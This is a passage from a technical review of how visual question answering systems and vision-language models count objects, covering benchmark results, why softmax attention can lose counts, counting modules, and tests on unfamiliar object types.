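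Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 89% of the questions correctly, and its 7-billion-parameter version answered 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 74%, Google's Gemini Pro 60% and the open model LLaVA-1.6 37%. Two older systems, BLIP-2 and ViLT, scored 29% and 28%. They made mistakes even with one or two objects and often repeated the same few answers, such as 4 or 6.

Testolin and colleagues also gave each model a counting level, using a scale from research on young children. A model reaches level *n* if it answers *n* at least 67% of the time when *n* is correct and less than half the time when it is not. No model got past level four, which is as far as people can subitize, or recognize a number of items without counting. The researchers concluded that the models could not count at all.

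That conclusion seems too strong. Even with no mistakes on one to four objects, Qwen2.5-VL-72B would need about 82% accuracy on five to ten to reach its overall score of 89%. The cut-off at four may come from the scale, whose levels stop there because children who get past four usually go on to master counting in general. An earlier version of the study, *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024), placed GPT-4V at level six with almost the same accuracy, 73.9%.

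*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on much larger sets. One part of the test used black discs on a white background, all the same size and never touching. Each model's limit was the largest number of discs up to which its smoothed accuracy curve stayed at or above 80%. The table gives this limit with its 95% confidence interval, followed by accuracy on photographs of two to ten objects from the PixMo-Count collection.

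| Model | Limit for discs | 2–4 objects (%) | 5–7 objects (%) | 8–10 objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 83 | 53 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 88 | 67 | 43 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 87 | 70 | 52 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 87 | 72 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 90 | 62 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 90 | 73 | 60 |
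| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 92 | 87 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 93 | 83 | 100 |

All nine models had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on one to four discs. Six had limits of seven or below, close to the range that Ren and colleagues described in 2015, while two Gemini models could count up to about 150. Some of these limits are rough because Jia and colleagues tested the two Groks, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only a few images for most counts.

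Seven of the nine models were less accurate on photographs of eight to ten objects than on photographs of two to four. The two strongest models did about as well on both. Each percentage in the table is an average over three counts and covers 30 or 60 photographs.

Models can score higher on CountBench than on other counting tests. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 87.98% on CountBenchQA, the question version of CountBench, but 66.1% on the PixMo-Count photographs, which cover the same range of counts. CountBench's images, such as an advertisement for a set of ten dining chairs, came with captions that stated the number of objects, so the objects may be easier to tell apart than in ordinary photographs. A model may also have seen the images before, because they come from a public training collection.

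### Small, overlapping objects and low resolution

Most models became less accurate as the number of plain discs in an image grew, even though the discs stayed the same size and never overlapped. Small and hidden objects therefore can't be the only cause. For the strongest models, however, the type of image mattered far more than the number of objects. Jia and colleagues also used 200 photographs from FSC-147, a collection in which people had marked each object with a dot. The table shows the percentage of exact answers by the number of objects in the photograph.

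| Model | 8–15 | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 40 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60 | 27.5 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 70 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
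| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 75 | 40 | 45 | 20 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash made no mistakes on the 50 disc images used to test all nine models, which had up to 60 discs each. On photographs of 41 to 60 objects, it was right 32.5% of the time. Something other than the number of objects must explain that gap, such as overlap, clutter, small objects or doubt about what counts as one object. Its answers were often close. On photographs of 61 to 80 objects, it was off by 5.5 on average.

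Overlap between objects may be one reason large counts are harder. Jia and colleagues made images of 15, 30 or 50 clustered discs that could touch, which can be fairly compared with their images of 12 to 50 randomly scattered discs. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45% on the scattered discs and 33% on the clusters, and GPT-5 mini scored 40% and 17%. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly better on the clusters, with 33% against 25%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash got every image right in both sets. There were only 20 scattered and 12 clustered images, so the effect of touching remains uncertain.

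The models also differed on small discs. In 12 images with 20, 40 or 60 discs, each 12 pixels across, Gemini 3.7 Flash again got every count right, while Qwen3-VL-32B got none right.

Other types of object in the image can also affect counting. According to *CountVideoBench*, models in a test with simple geometric shapes counted reliably when only one type was present. Ren and colleagues had seen something similar. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on only 25% of images when counting 6 to 30 red discs among an equal number of blue ones, but it scored 45% on larger sets of scattered discs without distractors.

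Low resolution could plausibly hurt counting because Gemma 3 reduces each square of 56 by 56 pixels to one vector, so several small objects can end up in the same vector. The FSC-147 photographs were also originally only 384 pixels high. Jia and colleagues doubled their height, but enlarging a photograph adds no detail.

The same researchers let two models zoom in on parts of an image before answering, which gives each object more pixels. On a mixture of discs and FSC-147 photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B used the tool often, but its accuracy fell from 32.2% to 25.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rarely zoomed in, and its accuracy rose only from 25.2% to 28.0%. These results don't suggest that low resolution was the main obstacle, but the test doesn't isolate resolution, because a model that processes an image in pieces also has to keep track of what it has already counted.

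### Counting takes several steps

Testolin and colleagues noted that the models they tested answered in a single step, which resembles human estimation more than counting. Many newer models can reason in text hidden from the user before they answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced 480 tokens of this hidden reasoning for a typical image and 3,146 for 150 discs.

Jia and colleagues measured how much hidden reasoning helped by turning it off where they could. Without it, GPT-5 mini's limit for discs fell from 7 to 2, and its accuracy on PixMo-Count fell from 69% to 58%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's limit fell from 7 to 4, although its overall accuracy barely changed. On the crowded FSC-147 photographs, however, GPT-5 mini did better without hidden reasoning, scoring 19% instead of 12%.

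The model also has to use those steps to count rather than estimate. When Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to reason in visible text about images of 80 or more discs, it tallied them row by row in 6 of 30 replies and was right every time. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates, much like the grid method of 2016. Only 8 of those 24 answers were exact, and the average answer in this group was about seven too low.

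In another experiment, models placed numbered tags on the objects and then received the tagged image, so the researchers could check where each count went wrong. On the FSC-147 photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left 38 of every 100 objects untagged but tagged only about 4 twice. Skipping objects makes answers too low, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues had also found answers to be. Tagging raised this model's limit for discs from 7 to 20, but its accuracy on the crowded photographs was 22% with tags and 23% without. GPT-5 mini often put its tags in the wrong place, and its limit for discs fell from 7 to 3.

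## Why can attention over an image lose the count?

Large sets and cluttered photographs are hard for almost any counting method, but some systems fail because of the way they combine information from different parts of an image. Many systems built after 2015 used soft attention for this step. They kept a separate vector for each region of the image, such as a grid cell or a box around an object, and used the question to decide how much weight each region should get. If $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the region vectors and $s_i$ is a score for how well region $i$ fits the question, the system computes

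$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i v_i$$

The formula on the left, called softmax, makes the weights sum to one, so $\hat{v}$ is a weighted average of the regions. A classifier then chooses an answer from $\hat{v}$ and a vector for the question.

### Two identical cats

Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett argued in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* that this average can discard the count entirely. Take a photograph of one cat on a plain background, and make a second image by placing two copies of it side by side. An object detector finds one cat in the first image and two in the second, and it produces the same vector $v$ for all three. In the first image the cat gets a weight of 1, so the average is $v$. In the second, the two cats have equal scores and get a weight of 0.5 each, so the average is

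$$0.5v + 0.5v = v$$

The classifier receives the same input for both images, so it has to give the same answer to "How many cats are there?". Ten copies of the cat would also produce $v$. Training the later layers for longer can't help, because the count is lost before it reaches them.

Some systems compute several sets of attention weights, known as glimpses. A region's score doesn't depend on the other regions, so two identical cats get equal weights in every glimpse, and no glimpse can pick out one cat over the other.

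The same problem affects networks that process graphs. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proved that an average preserves the proportions of a collection but not its size. One cat and two dogs have the same average as ten cats and twenty dogs. *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* (2019) extended the result to averages with learned attention weights and proposed changes to the attention formula that restore the information about size.

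Two real cats never produce exactly the same vector, so in a photograph the loss is only partial. *Knowing Where to Look?* (2018) shows examples with motorcycles, vehicles and clocks in which attention fell on the right objects but the results were still poor. It attributes this to the objects looking alike, so that their average probably resembles any one of them. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few examples and was not tested by measurement.

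Better evidence comes from *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), which changed the system that won the 2017 VQA Challenge one part at a time. With a single vector for the whole image, the system scored 36.39% on VQA v2's number questions and 46.57% on questions that were neither yes/no nor number. Soft attention over a grid of 49 regions raised the score on those other questions by almost 5 points, to 51.55%, but the number score by only 1.35 points, to 37.74%.

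Replacing the grid with boxes around detected objects raised the number score to 42.87%, even though the system still averaged the vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the vectors already contained some information about number, because the detector had learned separate labels for singular and plural words such as "tree" and "trees".

### Adding instead of averaging

One remedy is to give each region its own weight between 0 and 1, without requiring the weights to sum to one. Two cats then produce $2v$ instead of $v$. Zhang and colleagues doubted that this would work, because neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. Ten cats would make the vector ten times as long, and the classifier would have to learn that a longer vector means more objects.

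They cited the experiments of Teney, Anderson and colleagues as evidence that dropping the normalization doesn't help with counting, but the published scores show a small benefit. In all four comparisons, independent weights gave a higher number score than softmax weights, by between 0.25 and 0.82 points, and a slightly lower score on questions that were neither yes/no nor number. The gain is too small to suggest that normalization alone was limiting these systems.

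Adding the weights creates a new problem, because the detector used in these systems proposes between 10 and 100 boxes for a photograph, and several often surround the same object. If two boxes surround one cat and both get a weight of 1, the sum counts the cat twice.

The usual way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and discards any other box that overlaps it too much. Each box is either kept or discarded, so a small change in the scores usually leaves the result unchanged. Training works by measuring the effect of small changes, so this step provides almost no information about how to improve the scores.

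### The counting module

Zhang and colleagues designed a component that removes duplicates smoothly enough for the model to be trained. It runs alongside the ordinary attention step and takes two inputs: the ten highest attention weights, taken before softmax and mapped to between 0 and 1, and the coordinates of the corresponding boxes.

The module treats the boxes as nodes in a graph. If each of $n$ nodes has a directed edge to every node, including itself, the graph has $n^2$ edges, so the module can find the number of nodes by taking the square root of the number of edges. It removes or shrinks edges until each object contributes as much as a single node.

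Suppose a photograph shows two cats and the detector proposes three boxes. Boxes 1 and 2 overlap exactly around one cat, and box 3 surrounds the other. Each box has a weight of 1.

1. The module multiplies the weights in pairs, so that the edge between boxes $i$ and $j$ has strength $A_{ij} = a_i a_j$. All nine edges have strength 1, and the square root of 9 is 3, the same wrong answer as adding up the weights. A box with a weight of 0 would have no edges and wouldn't affect the count.

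2. It removes edges between overlapping boxes. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and multiplies each edge by one minus that number. The edges between boxes 1 and 2 disappear, as does the edge from each box to itself. Four edges remain, which connect box 3 to boxes 1 and 2 in both directions.

3. It looks for boxes with the same weight and the same remaining edges, which it takes to be duplicates. Boxes 1 and 2 match, so each gets a scaling factor of 1/2, while box 3 gets 1. Each edge is then multiplied by the factors of the boxes at its two ends. The four edges shrink to 1/2 each and add up to 2.

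4. It restores the edge from each box to itself, multiplied by that box's factor. These edges add 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which is another 2.

5. It adds up all the edges and takes the square root. The final matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its entries sum to 4, and the square root is 2, the correct count.

In step 4, the module applies each factor once rather than twice. Two boxes on one cat have two edges that connect a box to itself, one per box, so halving each makes them add up to one. If the module squared the factors, the total would be 3.5 and the count about 1.87.

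Real weights are rarely exactly 0 or 1, and real boxes overlap partially, so the module passes weights and overlaps through curves whose shape it learns in training. The curves leave 0 and 1 unchanged and never slope downwards, so a higher attention weight should never lower the count. The module splits a result between the two nearest whole numbers, so 2.3 gives a value of 0.7 to "2" and 0.3 to "3". The classifier receives these values together with the usual averaged vector, which gives it some of the information about number order that its training loss leaves out.

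The module can't count past ten because it receives only ten boxes. Duplicate boxes lower the limit. If every object has two boxes, ten boxes cover only five objects.

### What the module gained

Zhang and colleagues added the module to a strong soft-attention system and trained each version four times. The table gives average scores on VQA v2's validation set. In the last two columns, a system gets credit only if it earns full marks on both photographs of a balanced pair, which share a question but have different answers.

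| System | Number (%) | "How many" (%) | Number pairs (%) | "How many" pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention only | 44.83 | 51.69 | 17.34 | 20.02 |
| With non-maximum suppression | 44.60 | 51.41 | 17.06 | 19.72 |
| With the counting module | 49.36 | 57.03 | 23.10 | 26.63 |

The module raised accuracy on "how many" questions by 5.3 points and on pairs of such questions by 6.6. A system that only guessed better would gain little on the pairs, so the module probably did improve counting. Non-maximum suppression didn't help, which supports the idea that the removal of duplicates has to be trainable. On the official test set, the module raised number accuracy from 46.60% to 51.39%, slightly above the 51.13% of an earlier combination of eight models. Accuracy on other kinds of question hardly changed.

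Others found similar gains. Sodhani and Pahuja (2018), in *Reproducibility Report for "Learning To Count Objects In Natural Images For Visual Question Answering"*, rebuilt the system from its description and trained it for 30 passes through the data instead of 100. Their scores were lower throughout, but the module still raised "how many" accuracy from 50.13% to 54.65%. Using 20 boxes instead of 10 raised it further, to 55.73%, so the limit of ten probably caused some wrong answers. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Zhang's thesis, reports that adding the module to a stronger system in the 2018 VQA Challenge raised its accuracy on number questions from about 51% to 54.04%.

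Even so, the system with the module answered both questions correctly in only about a quarter of the "how many" pairs. Zhang and colleagues had also trained the module on artificial boxes with varying amounts of random noise in the attention weights. The curves it learned from VQA v2 resembled those from the noisier artificial data. This suggests that the attention weights and boxes it received were often wrong, and the module can't correct for an object that the detector missed.

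The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The module avoids averaging, but it also receives box coordinates and removes duplicates, and any of these could account for part of the gain.

### Picking objects one at a time

Trott and colleagues built the Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Counter (IRLC), which counts by choosing objects one at a time. It scores every detected box by how well it fits the question, selects the box with the highest score, adjusts the scores of the others, and repeats. A "stop" option has its own score, and when that score is the highest, the count is the number of boxes selected so far.

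The adjustments prevent double counting and depend on the question, how similar two boxes look, and their positions and overlap. Suppose the three boxes from the earlier example have scores of 5, 4.8 and 4, and "stop" has a score of 2. IRLC selects box 1. Because box 2 covers the same cat, the system might lower its score by 6, to −1.2, and leave box 3's score unchanged. It then selects box 3 and stops, with a count of 2.

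Selecting a box is an all-or-nothing choice, so it poses the same problem for ordinary training as non-maximum suppression. Trott and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. For each training question, the system tried five random sequences of choices. Training made a sequence more likely if its count was closer to the correct one than the count from the system's usual choices, and less likely if it was further away. The training data gave the correct counts but didn't label which boxes to select.

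IRLC scored 57.7%, with an RMSE of 2.37, in the earlier comparison of three systems on 5,000 VQA v2 questions. The other two were UpDown, which uses soft attention and a classifier, and SoftCount, which assigns each box a fraction between 0 and 1 and adds up the fractions.

Acharya, Kafle and Kanan (2018), in *TallyQA*, tested the counting module and their own relational counting network (RCN) on the same questions. All the systems in the table below used the same detected boxes and box vectors, except the one that received only the question. Trott and colleagues also trained their three systems to match captions to boxes, which improved the scores a little, so the table gives their results without that extra training.

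| System | How it combines the boxes | Accuracy (%) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | 36.8 | 3.47 |
| SoftCount | Adds a fraction for each box | 49.2 | 2.45 |
| UpDown | Averages with soft attention | 51.5 | 2.69 |
| Counting module | Removes duplicates in a graph | 54.7 | 2.59 |
| IRLC | Selects boxes one at a time | 56.1 | 2.45 |
| RCN | Compares pairs of boxes and adds up the results | 60.3 | 2.35 |

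SoftCount never averages, so it can't lose the count in the way Zhang and colleagues described, but it gave fewer exact answers than UpDown. It also can't compare boxes to discount duplicates. The three most accurate systems all compare boxes, so handling overlap seems to have mattered at least as much as avoiding the average. SoftCount did have a lower RMSE than UpDown, perhaps because its training penalized larger errors more heavily.

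IRLC also returns the boxes it selected, which makes its mistakes easier to understand. When asked to count the ties in one photograph, it included a sleeve. In another case, it gave the right number but selected objects unrelated to the question, an error that accuracy scores would not reveal. Trott and colleagues compared the boxes with COCO's object labels and found that IRLC counted relevant objects more consistently than SoftCount did.

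### Ways around the problem

The argument about the two cats depends on their vectors being identical and on the system combining them only by averaging. If either condition fails, the system can keep the count.

RCN applies a small network to every pair of boxes, together with their positions and overlap, and adds up the results without normalizing them. When Acharya and colleagues removed the information about positions and overlap, accuracy fell by 5.4 points. RCN's success weakens the objection that a classifier can't use a sum that grows with the number of objects. But summing over pairs isn't enough by itself. An earlier network of the same kind, which used grid cells instead of object boxes, had an RMSE of 3.46 on these questions, about the same as a system that wasn't given the image.

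A system can also recover some of the count while still averaging. In *Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) added layers of self-attention before the final average. Each layer updates every region's vector using a weighted average of all the regions. Self-attention made almost no difference to accuracy on number questions with one layer, but raised it by 4.5 points with six. The full system scored 53.26%, close to the 54.04% of the 2018 system with the counting module, without receiving the coordinates of the boxes.

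This system would still fail on perfect copies. If every region vector appeared twice, each weighted average would stay the same, and so would the answer. Photographs provide more information because objects differ from one another and some boxes show only background. Two cats among ten background boxes make up a larger share of the total than one cat does, and a network can learn to infer the count from that share.

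Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out how well this can succeed in a single attention layer. Their task is to count the spaces in a line of text that always ends with the same marker. If the marker gets $\gamma$ times as much weight as one space, and the line contains only spaces, then $n$ spaces receive a share of the total weight equal to

$$\lambda_n = \frac{n}{n + \gamma}$$

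With $\gamma = 1$, the share is 0.50 for one space and 0.67 for two, but 0.909 for ten and 0.917 for eleven. The share still determines the count, but neighbouring large numbers become very hard to tell apart. A larger $\gamma$ makes the steps more even but much smaller. To count up to 100 by rounding a single output, $\gamma$ must be on the order of 10,000. Each extra space then changes the share by only about 0.0001, and the network has to magnify that difference greatly.

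Shaffy and colleagues proved that softmax attention can count up to any chosen maximum in this way, but the network's parameters must grow in proportion to that maximum. Without softmax, parameters of a fixed size give exact counts at any length. The growth is slower if the network rescales the vector after attention, which is a common step. A classifier with a separate output for each number avoids the growth but must store one vector per number. These results describe which networks could count, but training may not find them.

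### Does the problem persist in current models?

In current vision-language models, the language model receives hundreds of image vectors, each containing information about its position, so two identical cats in different places no longer have identical vectors. Its layers still use softmax attention, but they can average the image vectors many times with different weights. For example, the model could attend to the left half of the image in one step and the right half in another.

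This design can count exactly within limits. Pang, Hou and colleagues trained a small model on images of Go boards for *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. The model passes separate image vectors to a language network, and it counted black stones perfectly up to 49, the largest number in its visual training. Beyond that, it couldn't name the right number, although the quantity could still be read from the network's layers. In that model, at least, the failure came after attention over the image. Go boards are an easy case, however, because every stone is the same size and fills one patch of a fixed grid, so the share of patches with a black stone directly reflects the count.

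Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Counting Circuits* identified separate groups of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that locate objects, pass information between image and text, and combine it into a count. The models still struggled to count black dots when there were fewer than ten. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that open models can attend to the right objects and still miscount them, and that strengthening attention to those objects improved accuracy. This resembles the 2018 examples of motorcycles and clocks, but it doesn't show that averaging is the cause, since a model could also go wrong when it turns a quantity into a word.

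The best Gemini models can count about 150 identical discs, though with the help of hidden reasoning, so averaging doesn't impose a low ceiling. It may still make large counts less precise. Shaffy and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models built up counts across their layers and became less precise as the counts grew. Splitting the input into smaller parts restored accuracy. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which a small network without softmax or the rescaling step counted correctly on larger inputs than it had seen in training. None of these studies ran a comparable test on a full-size vision-language model, which would require changing the attention formula and retraining the model.

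## Can a system count object types missing from its training questions?

Most of the systems described so far had to count things that also appeared in their training questions. A person who can count cows can count alpacas on first seeing them. Sorodoc and colleagues' second claim was that systems lack this ability. They credited the finding to Ren and colleagues' work on COCO-QA, but Ren and colleagues had reported something else.

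### How "different" became "unknown"

Ren and colleagues wrote that their models "do not count correctly when different object types are present", meaning in images that contain several kinds of object. Sorodoc and colleagues repeated the sentence almost word for word but ended it with "when presented with unknown object types", which made it a claim about unfamiliar objects.

Ren and colleagues didn't test their systems on object types missing from the training questions. The chairs their systems miscounted were ordinary furniture in a dataset of indoor scenes, and one system correctly counted three shelves in the same photograph. COCO-QA doesn't reserve any object types for testing either, and 23.29% of its test questions also appear in the training set, 18.70% with the same answer.

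The two statements concern different abilities. A system counting the chairs in a furnished room has to leave out the tables, while a system counting an unfamiliar kind of animal has to apply what it learned from counting other things.

Recent evidence supports what Ren and colleagues actually wrote. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested models on images with up to 20 objects of one, two or three types, and found that the models had particular trouble when the types were mixed. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, found seven vision-language models highly sensitive to distracting objects and to the number, type and arrangement of the objects they had to count.

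### Holding nouns out of the training questions

Ramakrishnan, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Visual Question Answering for Novel Objects*, ran the experiment that the misquotation implied. They called an object novel if no training question or answer mentioned it, and rearranged VQA's training and validation questions in four steps:

1. A program found the nouns in every question.
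2. It recorded which types of question each noun appeared in and sorted the nouns into 14 clusters with similar patterns.
3. The researchers picked 20% of the nouns in each cluster at random as novel.
4. Every question with a novel noun in its wording or its answers went into the test set, and the rest went into training, apart from 5,000 kept for validation.

The new test set had 116,323 questions. Of the 3,027 nouns in it, 811 never appeared in training. In the usual split, only 152 of the 3,330 test nouns were missing from training.

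Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested two systems from 2015. Agrawal and colleagues had built the first, a two-layer LSTM, for VQA. The second, by Ren and colleagues, treated the image as the first word of the question.

| Questions | LSTM, usual split (%) | LSTM, novel nouns (%) | Image as first word, usual split (%) | Image as first word, novel nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33.27 | 27.52 | 31.42 | 28.27 |
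| Yes/no | 79.82 | 74.02 | 74.20 | 71.06 |
| Other | 40.34 | 23.07 | 33.31 | 16.98 |
| All | 54.23 | 39.38 | 48.75 | 34.97 |

Number accuracy fell by 5.75 points in the first system and 3.15 in the second, while overall accuracy fell by about 14 points in both. The smaller drop on number questions is weak evidence that the systems can count unfamiliar objects, because neither had shown much ability to count familiar ones, given that a blind LSTM scores 33.70% on the usual validation questions. A system that answers "2" to most "how many" questions can give that answer even when the object is new to it.

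The few points the systems lost may also have come from worse guessing. A system can learn from its training questions that people tend to appear in larger numbers than clocks, but it can't learn such a pattern for a noun missing from those questions. Accuracy on yes/no questions, which are also easy to guess, fell by almost the same amounts as accuracy on number questions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported no blind baseline for the new split, so it is unknown how much guessing contributed to the new scores.

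The overall scores also fell for a reason that hardly affects number questions. The system chooses from a list of training answers, so it can't give an answer that is a novel noun, but it can still answer with a digit, "yes" or "no". Ramakrishnan and colleagues calculated that a system which perfectly answered every question with a known answer would score only 71.79% on the new test. The drop in overall accuracy therefore overstates the effect of unfamiliar objects and makes the drop on number questions look mild by comparison.

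The LSTM system scored 47.56% on the 32,452 test questions whose wording contained only novel nouns, compared with 39.38% on the whole test. The score is probably higher because this group leaves out questions with novel answers.

### What the split does and doesn't hold back

Each system's two scores come from different test questions, so some of the change may reflect differences in question difficulty. The training sets also differed, although the one for the novel split was about 4% larger, which should have helped slightly.

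A bigger complication is that Ramakrishnan and colleagues divided the questions but not the photographs, and 97,675 of the test questions are about a photograph that also appears in training with a different question. Training could therefore include many photographs of a novel object but no questions about it. The overlap doesn't seem to have raised the scores. The LSTM system got 27.24% on number questions about shared photographs and 28.94% on those about photographs found only in the test.

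The image network's training data probably also included many of the objects. The network was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that these photographs may have included the novel objects.

Some novel nouns, including the paper's examples "flavor", "event" and "direction", do not name anything a system could count in a photograph. The novel noun also does not have to be the object being counted. "Restaurant" was held out, so a question about how many people are in a restaurant would belong in the test, even though people are the most familiar thing to count. About 51,000 test questions contain both known and novel nouns. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of unfamiliar words.

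### Adding books and labelled images

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to make up for the missing nouns with outside data. Before training on VQA, they trained the question network to reproduce sentences from 11,038 books. They added the missing nouns to its vocabulary, either directly or by including all words close in meaning to known ones. In some versions, they also paired ImageNet photographs of an object with sentences that mentioned it.

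The versions highlighted in the paper's conclusion used the book text and a second image network. They raised number accuracy from 27.52% to 28.51% in the first system and from 28.27% to 28.90% in the second. Accuracy on questions that were neither yes/no nor number rose by 2.65 and 5.77 points.

Even the small gains on number questions may not have come from adding the nouns. With the original image network, training the LSTM system on the books without the nouns raised its number accuracy to 28.85%, compared with 28.24% with them. The second system fell to 26.24% without the nouns and scored 28.28% with them, almost the same as its starting score. The paired photographs then added less than 0.2 points to either system.

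### Removing the objects from the training images

Farazi, Khan and Barnes (2018) objected in *From Known to the Unknown* that a system in such an experiment can still see the supposedly unknown objects in its training images. For example, an airplane may be missing from the training questions but appear in a training photograph with a question about the truck beside it.

Farazi and colleagues used COCO's object labels, which cover 80 types in 12 groups, to build a stricter split. They chose the rarest type in each group as unknown, except in "person", which has only one type. They then removed from training every photograph that showed one of these unknown types and every question that named one.

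The effect on number questions was small. The table compares five systems on the standard VQA v2 validation set and on the stricter test, which uses different VQA v2 questions.

| System | Number, standard (%) | Number, unknown objects (%) | All, standard (%) | All, unknown objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEX | 39.1 | 37.1 | 61.1 | 57.8 |
| MUTAN | 37.8 | 36.2 | 60.0 | 56.9 |
| MCB | 36.7 | 35.5 | 59.1 | 55.5 |
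| HieCoAtt | 36.5 | 35.1 | 54.6 | 50.7 |
| Stacked attention network | 34.6 | 34.5 | 52.0 | 50.6 |

Farazi and colleagues' own system, JEX, looks up the most similar training example and uses it to help select which parts of the new image to attend to. MUTAN, an earlier system, combines the image and question vectors in a similar way.

These results don't show that the systems could count airplanes. The test includes questions about photographs that contain an unknown object, even if the questions are about something else. The version built from the original VQA has 36,054 questions on 13,226 photographs, an average of 2.7 of the three questions that workers wrote about each photograph. Many of these questions must be about people, cars and other familiar things.

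Guessing also remained useful. The 2015 LSTM system matched JEX at 37.1% on number questions about photographs with unknown objects, although its overall accuracy was eight points lower. As in the earlier experiment, the image network had been trained on other labelled photographs.

Farazi and colleagues also ran JEX on the split with 811 novel nouns. It scored 36.5% on number questions, nine points above the LSTM system, without using the books or ImageNet pairs. JEX also had a newer image network and used attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much looking up examples helped. Still, the better general system raised the score far more than the outside data had.

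### New words and new pairings

Teney and van den Hengel (2016), in *Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering*, argued that existing systems learned to count specific objects, such as giraffes, from their training questions when they should learn to count in general. They rearranged Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset with four options per question, so that every test question involved at least one word absent from training.

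Their baseline system scored 64.7% on the usual split and 54.1% on the new one. It scored 48.3% when the question itself contained an unseen word. For comparison, the system chose correctly 46.5% of the time on the new split when given only the answer options, without the question or the image, well above the 25% expected from random choice.

The baseline scored 47.3% on the new split with word vectors learned only from the training questions, and 54.1% with vectors learned from Wikipedia and news text. The latter give words of similar meaning similar values, so a system can treat an unseen word much like a related word seen in training.

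The test offers little evidence about counting. Only 20% of its questions contain an unseen word in the question text, while 87% have one in a wrong answer option. At most a tenth of the questions are about number, and Teney and van den Hengel gave no separate score for them.

Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) instead held back combinations of familiar words from training in *C-VQA*. They reduced each VQA question to its main words, grouped questions that had the same main words and the same answer, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. For example, questions about the number of zebras in a photograph might all go to training if the answer is "2" and to the test if it is "4". The system would then have trained on questions about zebras and on questions about plates with the answer "4", but never on a zebra question with that answer.

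The words and answers in the test are nearly all familiar. Weighted by how often they occur, 98.8% also appear in training.

| System | Number, original VQA (%) | Number, C-VQA (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM with image | 33.26 | 29.76 | −3.50 |
| Neural module network | 33.45 | 31.02 | −2.43 |
| Stacked attention network | 33.46 | 24.30 | −9.16 |
| HieCoAtt | 34.93 | 30.48 | −4.45 |
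| MCB | 34.56 | 24.90 | −9.66 |

Two of the five systems lost more accuracy on the rearranged test than either system lost when Ramakrishnan and colleagues held out whole nouns. For all five, accuracy fell by more than 10% on questions that begin "how many people are in". People are a familiar object type, so a low score on a rearranged test doesn't necessarily mean that the system can't count new types.

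C-VQA shares VQA-CP's drawback that even a system with some ability to count can lose marks because of what it learned in training. The neural module network, which has separate parts for tasks such as finding and counting, lost the least accuracy. Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues suspected that it still lost some because it also includes an LSTM, which learns the usual answers.

### Counting as a separate skill

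*Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering* (2021) came closest to testing whether a system can transfer counting from one type of object to another. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues distinguished skills, such as counting or naming colours, from the concepts they apply to, such as zebras or cars. A system that can count cars and answer other questions about zebras should be able to count zebras.

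To test this on VQA v2, researchers removed the answers to all counting questions about one group of objects from the training data but kept the other questions about that group. The animal group, for example, contained giraffes, zebras, birds, sheep, horses, elephants, cows, dogs and cats. They then tested the systems on counting questions about the group. Each column in the table below comes from a separate round of training.

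| System | Animals (%) | Vehicles (%) | Electronics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNM, built from modules | 48.32 | 44.35 | 51.94 |
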